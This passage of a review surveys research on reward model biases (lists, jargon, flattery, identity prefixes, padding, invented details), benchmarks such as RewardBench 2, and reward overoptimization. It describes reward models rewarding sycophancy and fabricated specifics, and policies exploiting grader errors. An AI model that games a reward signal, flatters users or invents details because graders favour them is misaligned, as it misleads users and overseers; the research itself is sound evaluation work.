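The correlations avoid part of this problem because their signs show whether more of a habit made an answer more or less likely to be preferred. Across the five habits, the correlation between having more of the habit and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward model tended to prefer answers with more of these habits and people slightly preferred answers with less. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the habits as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this understates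 the difference because the two correlations have opposite signs.

To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, labellers chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances in the data into exaggerated preferences.

Some of this exaggeration may come from counting wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 54.4 percent corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. But a reward model that had learned exactly that gap would score the version with jargon higher every time if the two versions were otherwise identical. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that an attribute has a large effect on the score. The average score gap would be more informative.

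Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by retraining. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the habit, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer over this new version. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The average hides large differences:

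| Habit | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Wordiness | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

In the new training pairs, the habit appears only in the worse answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it. This helps with vagueness, which the models had preferred far more often than people did. But people like lists, and the models had already preferred them about as often as people did, so penalising lists made the models agree less with people. Before retraining, the models had also preferred flattery slightly less often than people did. The method needs human judgements first, to show which biases to correct and in which direction.

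### Adding a statement of identity

Researchers can add some attributes without a rewriter. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a sentence such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer. Nothing else changes, so there are no unwanted edits to correct for.

The researchers trained reward models on public preference data, including answers from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where upvotes showed which answer people preferred. Unlike most reward models, theirs read both answers together and compared scores for the two possible orders. In one test, called auto-influence, the two answers are identical except for an opening sentence, or prefix, so an unbiased model should choose each one half the time. A reward model based on Llama 2 7B chose the answer beginning "I am a woman." over the one beginning "I am a man." about 90 percent of the time,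 and "I am black." over "I am white." about 79 percent of the time.

However, answers that began with "I am a man." also outscored the same answers without a prefix 93 percent of the time. Much of the effect may be a bonus for any personal statement. A neutral prefix, such as "I am a teacher.", would help measure that bonus. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because words for some identity groups scored very low as one-word answers.

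A second test, cross-influence, measures how much the prefixes matter when one answer is better. The model normally picked the preferred answer about 79 percent of the time. With "I am a man." on the better answer and "I am a woman." on the worse one, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. With the prefixes swapped, it rose by 5.8 points. So a preference that decided 90 percent of comparisons between identical answers changed relatively few outcomes when the answers differed. This confirms that win rates on matched pairs can make a bias look larger than it is.

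The legal-advice data produced the bias in reward models built from seven base models, with between 350 million and 13 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias comes from the preference data. But the base models were pretrained on much of the same web text, which could also have contributed. The researchers report that augmenting the training data reduced the bias.

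### Finding changes that reverse a preference

The experiments so far measure averages over many answers. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) instead try to explain one preference at a time in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They take two answers that a reward model has already ranked and look for small changes to the answers that reverse the ranking.

In the paper's example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend over a vague suggestion to read a book. Making the preferred advice less specific lowers its score but doesn't change the ranking, so this rewrite is called a semifactual. Changing it to advice to copy from a friend reverses the ranking, so that rewrite is a counterfactual. In this example, the preference depends more on harmlessness than on detail.

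The method uses a list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, clarity, neutrality and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o first finds the relevant words in an answer and then rewrites around them, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better. In tests on short answers from two datasets, 69 and 80 percent of pairs had both a rewrite of the preferred answer and a rewrite of the rejected answer that reversed the reward model's preference. When GPT-4o was asked for random changes instead, the figures were 22 and 21 percent.

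Two reward models can agree on a ranking for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared two small OpenAssistant models. Only the newer one was trained on a particular set of harmlessness data. Both preferred an answer that refused to identify the owner of a phone number over one that tried to. The older model reversed its preference when the refusal became less relevant, less assertive or less appropriate in tone, among other changes. The newer one did so only when the refusal became less sensitive or less informative. The researchers conclude that the newer model's preference has a more trustworthy basis. This is only one example, but they chose it because it best matched both models' overall patterns.

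The newer model had faults as well. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model gave a refusal a higher score after GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful to the user. Adding false information also raised the refusal's score. Two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters sometimes gave higher scores to disrespectful rewrites too. The study didn't include human ratings of the rewrites, but few people would consider the disrespectful versions better.

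### Using correct answers instead of opinions

Researchers can test a reward model on questions with known answers without asking anyone which answer is better. *One Bias After Another* tests five reward models this way: three from the Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school maths problems. They compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. Padding shouldn't change how often a correct solution beats a wrong one, but it made the DeBERTa model choose the correct solution much more often. It made several newer models choose the wrong solution more often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

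People may well dislike a padded correct solution, but they would hardly prefer a wrong one. If correctness is the standard, a reward model that prefers the wrong one has a fault, whatever one thinks about length.

The test for overconfidence needs no rewriter either. It compares "The answer is…" with a version that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an expression of uncertainty, the scores should satisfy

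$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without a warning to a wrong answer with one, even though the warning makes the answer less harmful. When only the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Reward models also favoured some positions in a list of options, with deviations of 2 to 28 percent.

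Agreement with the user was more difficult to interpret. The researchers chose questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion (%) | Sides with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 8B) | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 8B) | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 0.6B) | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Allen Institute (Llama 8B) | 58.3 | 99.6 |
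| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

The study treats the left-hand column as evidence of sycophancy, but some of the errors must come from the changed prompt. A sycophantic model should score perfectly when the user is right, yet most of these models did worse with a correct suggestion than with none. The DeBERTa model fell from 100 percent to 60 percent. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant remark would show how many errors the changed prompt causes. The Allen Institute's model gives the clearest evidence of sycophancy, since a correct suggestion lowered its accuracy almost not at all and an incorrect one led it to the wrong answer more than half the time.

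The study also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each answer, it measured how probable the text was under one language model compared with the median of the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Because the test used real answers rather than matched pairs, the correlations alone don't show that style is responsible. A reward model may favour text that resembles a strong language model's because such text is often better.

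### Removing a bias after training

*One Bias After Another* also tries to correct the reward models without retraining them. The researchers take the last internal states for two sets of answers, such as padded and concise ones, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents the bias. They then remove that direction from every internal state before the model computes a score:

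$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

At full strength (α = 1), the score changes by −(p·h)(w·p), where w is the reward direction. Because only the scoring layer comes afterwards, this has the same effect as removing p from the reward direction once and leaving the internal states unchanged.

The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions. It also made the reward models penalize uncertainty less. They now scored the uncertain answer above the direct one on questions they had ranked wrongly, while still scoring the direct answer higher on those they had ranked correctly.

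Applying the corrections for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The study counts this as no worse than before because it set a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the actual loss is small. The length correction raised the share of correct selections in best-of-64 sampling on new maths problems from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. For open-ended prompts, the researchers used a direction computed from similar prompts instead of the one from maths, so developers may need a new direction for each kind of task.

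The right correction strength also varies between models. In one test, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred rating predicted whether it had picked the correct answer. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama model. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.353.

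The correction failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. The researchers take this as a sign that agreement with the user shares a direction in the internal states with useful signals, so removing it also removes some of those signals.

### Searching for faults automatically

All these tests begin with a bias that someone already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model suggest the biases instead. They define a bias by using two averages over counterfactual pairs:

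$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_{\text{no }A})\big], \qquad J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which a judge prefers } y_A$$

An attribute A counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favors it but the judge model doesn't. Ties count as half a win. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B (the Llama-based Skywork model in the table above), which led RewardBench 2 at the time.

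The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for a political opinion:

1. Six open language models answer a set of invented user prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores they show it, so that it thinks it is describing bad answers, and they don't mention reward models. Another step groups similar proposals and keeps 64.
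3. GPT-5 mini rewrites existing answers to add each attribute. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
4. The program drops the weakest candidates and keeps those with the best combination of a high R(A) and a low J(A). A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and these go back to step 3.
5. After the last round, rewriters from three companies repeat the test on new prompts. The researchers keep statistically significant results and then go through them by hand, removing duplicates and anything that people wouldn't find undesirable.

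This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest one came from the political topic. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and the search developed from there:

| Round | Attribute | Effect on the score | Judge prefers it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6 |
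| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3 |

The reward model correctly gave lower scores to text with spelling errors and doubled words, but it gave higher scores to text with extra spaces. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.41 means that labellers would choose the triple-spaced version about 60 percent of the time. The higher scores for extra spaces appeared in most, but not all, topics that involved ordinary conversation.

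Because few of the original answers already had the attributes, Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite directly with the original here instead of using double rewriting. The originals came from fairly small models, so a rewriter could raise the score by making other improvements. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to fix mistakes. They also used three rewriters, which guards against the quirks of one but not against a tendency that all three share. For triple spaces, an easy check would be to add the spaces with a one-line program that changes nothing else.

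A more serious fault appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. The search found that the reward model favoured a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem and wrote their own attribute, which called for specific invented details that weren't obviously false. Adding these raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the invented details in only 16 percent of pairs. A gap of that size predicts that labellers would choose the invented details more than nine times in ten. The effect is much larger than that of spacing and would be far more harmful for a chatbot to learn.

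A candidate's wording may also describe only part of the underlying bias. In this example, the search found unsourced quotations, but a person had to connect them with made-up content in general.

Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds help by comparing five rounds with three and with a flat search that proposed all its candidates at the start. Each version tested 320 attributes. Five rounds found more and stronger biases, and the flat search did worst. The triple-space bias suggests why, since its first two ancestors lowered the score. But the evidence is weak because the researchers ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

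They also planted biases in an ordinary reward model to test whether the search would find them. They changed its scores for answers with one of three features (an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists), then added random noise. The language model proposed the right feature even when the noise nearly hid the planted effect. This is not very reassuring, because with so little signal in the scores, the language model was probably guessing from the answers themselves, where these three features are easy to notice. Success depended more on how many of the sampled answers had the feature than on the noise, and was highest when only some did.

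The test covered only the first proposals and used ten trials for each setting. It supports the researchers' view that the search is unlikely to miss a common and obvious bias. A rare bias, such as triple spacing, might never appear in the samples, and then the search would find it only through a lucky series of variations.

### What SEAL's 26 percent measures

Another way to find faults is to check a reward model against the human labels in its own training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) checked an OpenAssistant reward model against the labels on 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also had an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on these pairs.

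GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score. Before training on the pairs, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one whose other features were the same, and after training it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The training had roughly the intended effect, though the estimates depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and on the list of features being complete.

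SEAL's best-known figure is an "alignment resistance" of 26 percent, meaning that in 26 percent of all pairs, the trained reward model gave a higher score to the answer that people had rejected. The abstract describes this as a rate in the parts of the dataset where a labelling model disagreed with people, but the calculation covers the whole dataset. The trained model was therefore 74 percent accurate on its training data, compared with 57 percent for the earlier version. The 26 percent consists of 18 percent that both versions got wrong and 8 percent that only the trained version got wrong.

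Calling this "resistance" assumes that the human labels were right. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful or harmless in 73 percent of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86 percent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model matched that label, but on only 34 percent of those where neither did. Many of the apparent failures may therefore be pairs with doubtful labels, and a reward model that matched every label would have learned the mistakes too. Revel and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to noisy data.

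In a robustness test, a small language model reworded 1 percent of the pairs while preserving their meaning. Accuracy fell from 74 to 71 percent. The odds of a new error rose by 13 percent if the preferred answer became less positive in tone. This effect is small, and much milder than the failures researchers produced by searching for paraphrases that flip a ranking.

### Can a judge model decide what counts as a fault?

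GPT-4 Turbo may agree with the reward model because both are right and the labels are wrong, or because the two models share a bias. Revel and colleagues lean towards a shared interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness as the explanation, and they warn that using language models to assess other language models can become circular.

The objection applies most strongly to automated search, where the judge's opinion is part of the definition of a bias. The search only finds differences between two models, and Wang and colleagues accept that it would work for any two models, even if neither were better. It can't find a fault that the reward model and the judge share, and it may attribute the judge's own faults to the reward model.

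Bharadwaj and colleagues found such a fault in three judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On their pairs, the judges preferred the flattering answer 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people were about evenly split. A search that relied on one of these judges would probably miss a reward model's bias toward flattery. Wang and colleagues used a newer judge, which may be better, but that would need to be tested against people's judgments.

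The researchers reply that the biases they report are plainly undesirable. They give examples for readers to inspect, and they removed doubtful candidates by hand. This is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations. It is less convincing for some other candidates that passed the manual check, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a believer in a conspiracy theory if the topic was causing distress, or adding a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour. Whether these are faults depends on the conversation, and the researchers made that judgement themselves.

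Some of the quality checks have a similar weakness. GPT-5 mini, one of the three rewriters, also rated how cleanly the rewriters had changed each attribute. It gave nearly all the pairs 9 or 10 out of 10.

Using questions with known correct answers avoids the problem but limits what researchers can study. They can show that a reward model prefers a confident mistake, but not whether an essay is too vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer the best human check on judgments like vagueness, because they had people outside the research team judge the same pairs as the reward models. However, they tested only five attributes, all chosen in advance.

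A study could combine the two approaches by having a language model propose biases and people judge the final pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 judgements for each attribute. At that rate, the 17 candidates from the automated search would need 5,100 judgements. They told participants that each judgement would take three to four minutes, so the full set would take about 300 hours of paid work.

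## Benchmarks: reward models and prompted judges as evaluators

People take three to four minutes to make each judgement, so developers can't have them grade every answer a chatbot writes. Other models do most of the grading, usually either trained reward models or judge models.

### Grading one answer

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle. One of the wrong answers is that the triangle is obtuse, on the false grounds that 80° is more than 90°.

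A reward model processes a question and an answer in one pass and returns a score. If it gives a wrong answer −1.2 and the right answer 0.8, it predicts that labellers would prefer the right answer 88% of the time.

A judge needs written instructions, such as to check the reasoning and rate the answer from 1 to 10. It then writes its assessment one token at a time. It might write that 80° is less than 90°, so the triangle can't be obtuse, and end with a rating of 2. The judge can also compare both answers in a single prompt and pick the better one.

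A prompted judge needs more compute than a reward model because it generates text, and each token requires another pass through the network. Malik and colleagues report that a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters scores their whole test in about 8 minutes. The test has over 7,000 answers, so the model scores about 15 a second. In Interconnects' 2024 *RLHF roundup*, Lambert predicted that many evaluation tools would become orders of magnitude cheaper if reward models could replace judges.

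A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. A judge that sees two answers together may favour one position. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) deal with this by running the judge on both orders and discarding pairs where the two verdicts cancel out. This doubles the computation and leaves less data.

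A judge's choices also depend on its instructions, as the construction of RewardBench 2 shows. For the questions about facts, Malik and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of four answers was the most accurate, and kept only the questions where its choice matched GPT-4o's label. When they later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge on these questions, with different instructions, it scored only 73.3 percent. Chance may explain some of the drop from full agreement.

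A judge's ratings are also coarse. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several of the four answers the same rating out of 10. The probability that a judge assigns to its verdict can give a finer score, but *RRC* (2026) reports that these probabilities often collapse once the judge has written out its reasoning. By then the judge has usually settled on an answer, so it probably assigns its verdict a probability near 1 whether the better answer is slightly better or much better.

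A judge provides an explanation, which a reward model can't, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict. Raychev and colleagues trained some of their judges to reason before deciding, and the training rewarded only correct verdicts, regardless of the reasoning.

Judges are also easier to adapt to a new criterion. A developer who wants to penalise legal jargon can add a line to the instructions, whereas a reward model would need new preference pairs and more training. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) goes further, developing written guidance for judges on 500 questions from RewardBench 2 and testing it on another 1,263. However, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites two studies in which more detailed instructions made little difference to judges' performance. New instructions may therefore change individual verdicts without making the judge follow the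 new criterion reliably.

### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), released in March 2024, was the first general benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many pairs have a checkable reason why one answer is better, such as a bug in the other's code. A grader gets a point when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50 percent. The benchmark can also test DPO models, using their implicit rewards.

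When RewardBench came out, most of the top models scored between 60 and 70 percent. Within a few months the best scored above 90 percent, and Lambert wrote that a second version was already needed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Later results show the same problem. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists two Skywork reward models with nearly equal RewardBench scores, 94.3 for an older one with 27 billion parameters and 93.7 for a newer one with 8 billion. On the harder JudgeBench, the older model scores 66.5 and the newer one 73.4.

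RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent of them are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots, which makes it less likely that a reward model was trained on them.

| Domain | Prompts | What a good answer does | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the rule |
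| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | Majority vote of models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps as appropriate | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The other answers respond to altered questions |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers | The researchers wrote the examples, with help from AI |

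In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. The grader gets a point for choosing the good one, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

The Ties domain tests how a reward model scores prompts with several right answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven. Part of the score depends on ranking every right answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 1.2 and brown 1.0. The order is correct, but the gap between red and green is 1.8 and the gap between green and brown is only 0.2, so the model fails the second check. In reinforcement learning, such scores would push a policy towards always answering "red".

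The final score on RewardBench 2 is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

### Which kind of grader is more accurate

Malik and colleagues tested both kinds of grader. They tried two ways of prompting the judges, choosing the best of four answers or rating each one alone, and reported whichever worked better. These are some of the leading results, in percent:

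| Grader | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama 8B), reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 72B), judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
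| Skywork (Gemma 27B, v0.2), reward model | 75.3 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

Malik and colleagues list LMUnit among the judges, but it is a specialised grader that Contextual AI built on a Qwen model, so it is closer to a generative reward model than to a chatbot given grading instructions.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked first, ahead of much larger general models. Its largest leads over Gemini 2.5 Pro were 18 points on Focus and about 9 points each on Factuality and Safety, but it scored 12 points lower on maths. Part of the Safety gap may be artificial, because filters run by the general models' providers may have blocked some test questions.

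The reward models' high scores on Focus also depend heavily on their training data. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same base model. The one trained on the Skywork preference pairs scored 93.7 on Focus, and the one trained on a different set scored 71.3. The Skywork pairs may contain more contrasts of the kind Focus tests.

All the judges in the table date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the overall order may have changed, especially in maths, where judges were already ahead.

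Studies from 2026 differ on whether reward models with a scoring layer or generative ones are better evaluators. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models with a scoring layer were better at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Increasing their size to 70 billion helped only marginally, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. On *Long-form RewardBench*, which tests the grading of long answers, most of the top graders had a scoring layer, and many powerful general models were only average. In mathematical reasoning, however, most graders with a scoring layer scored only about 70 percent, and generative ones did better. *RRC*, from August, reports that generative reward models are now significantly better at ranking answers.

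Scores from different studies are hard to combine. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a RewardBench 2 score of 79.1 for version 0.2 of an older Llama-based Skywork model, whereas Malik and colleagues reported 73.1 for the first version. The gap may come from the change of version, different scoring set-ups, or both. Two of these studies also propose their own generative methods, so their teams had a reason to look for cases where such methods do well.

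Lambert expected generative graders to become at least as good as reward models with a scoring layer. This seems to have happened for maths and reasoning, and may also be true of ranking in general if the generative model is large or has been trained as a grader. Training matters a great deal for small models. Raychev and colleagues trained a general model with 4 billion parameters and raised its agreement with their reference labels from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. The case is weaker for prompted judges without such training, which Lambert also had in mind.

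### Does a better score mean a more useful grader?

Best-of-N sampling directly tests whether a grader is useful, because a good grader should pick better-than-average answers. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, write 16 answers to each question in seven public tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. For each of 113 reward models, they then calculated the chat model's test results using only the answers that the reward model rated highest. These results correlated strongly with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 (r = 0.87).

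The choice of chat model helped produce this correlation. Malik and colleagues tried stronger chat models, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which answer a reward model picked. The wide range in reward model quality also makes the correlation look stronger, since almost any test can tell a terrible reward model from a good one. The benchmark is less reliable for comparing two decent reward models. One that scored 66.7 on the benchmark reached 50.0 in the best-of-16 test, while another that scored 55.6 reached 51.5.

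The link mostly disappears in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, each starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and tested the policies on nine tasks. Before PPO, the starting model averaged 54.1. The table shows six of the reward models. Its last two columns come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
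|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score and the best picks produced a policy that was barely better than the untrained one. Nine other reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Among those nine, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score was about −0.26. The benchmark was useful for identifying reward models bad enough to spoil the training, but not for ranking the rest.

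Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. The evidence on lineage is thin because it comes from three reward models, all trained from Llama 8B Instruct. Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu descend from the same pretrained Llama, so even a difference in later training seems to be enough to weaken the policy. The researchers don't explain why. They found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, but they didn't show that this causes the weaker policies. They suggest copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

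Raychev and colleagues found a similar gap with generative reward models. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to show which story readers preferred. This "gold" judge stood in for human readers and relabelled other pairs of stories. The researchers used these labels to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. Each small judge then supplied the preferences for training a policy to write stories through online DPO, in which the judge compares fresh pairs of the policy's answers during training.

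At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge about existing stories more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy, according to the gold judge. At their best points, the policies were 126 Elo points apart on average, which on the usual chess scale means the higher-rated policy would win about two comparisons in three. Within a single training run, a version of the judge with 79.2 percent accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent.

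This doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that won. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the verdict-only side 42 times, which is close to chance.

*RRC* reports that generative reward models are better than scalar ones at ranking answers but worse at providing scores for reinforcement learning, because they are trained to compare answers. It therefore builds the reward from rankings.

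### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation were building automatic graders, which they call metrics, well before RLHF. Early metrics counted the words that a text shared with a reference text. When researchers used these metrics as rewards, models learned to write disfluent text full of words from the reference. Later metrics were trained models that compared meaning, which reduced the problem. Gehrmann argues that reward models do the same job as these metrics, and that researchers in the two fields repeat each other's mistakes because they rarely read each other's work.

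Gehrmann measured the separation by collecting up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025 and searching the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for terms typical of each field. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10 percent of the total. Almost 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models. That figure is rough because the search terms included "policy" and "reinforcement", which also appear in much unrelated research.

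Gehrmann also ran two experiments. In the first, he tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on the harder translation pairs in a multilingual version of RewardBench. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which each grader chose the translation that people had rated higher.

| Grader | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
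|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Despite being a small and old model, CometKiwi was the best grader of translations into Chinese and nearly the best for German. It was the worst of the three for translations into English, so the result doesn't support a general claim that metrics are better.

In the second experiment, the graders had to decide whether an article supported a summary of it. Gehrmann gave several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions that human annotators had received. The best reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human labels. An older model trained specifically for the task reached 0.59, though it had learned from labels in the same dataset.

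In the experiments, small trained scorers beat general language models acting as judges. Gehrmann presents this as reward models falling behind metrics, but the trained scorers have much in common with a reward model. The results are better evidence that specialised training helps on a narrow grading task when suitable labels exist. Without such labels, Gehrmann still considers a judge useful, since the judges beat a general-purpose model for checking whether one text follows from another.

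Gehrmann also criticises reward-model benchmarks for testing only whether a model scores the best answer highest, not whether the size of its scores is meaningful. This is mostly fair, although the Ties domain in RewardBench 2 is a partial exception. Average scores can also hide weaknesses. He cites a finding that a reward model's worst results predict its usefulness in training better than its average does.

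Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods, but he doesn't want the same model used to both train and evaluate a policy. Once a policy has trained against a grader, the grader's scores are no longer a fair measure of that policy.

### Grading a policy with its own reward model

Every reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. Training a policy against a reward model pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, including those the reward model scores too high. If the same reward model then grades the policy, the inflated scores look like improvements.

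*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. The reward model overstates the improvement by a factor of two, even if it was built in good faith.

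Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually falls, whereas noise of this kind would only make it rise more slowly than the score. They think this happens mainly because optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model might learn to favour length, and the policy might end up writing answers so long that they are worse.

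Measuring this with human raters would have taken a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked how the gold-standard model scored them.

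The gold score depended on how far the answers had moved from the original policy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gains were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

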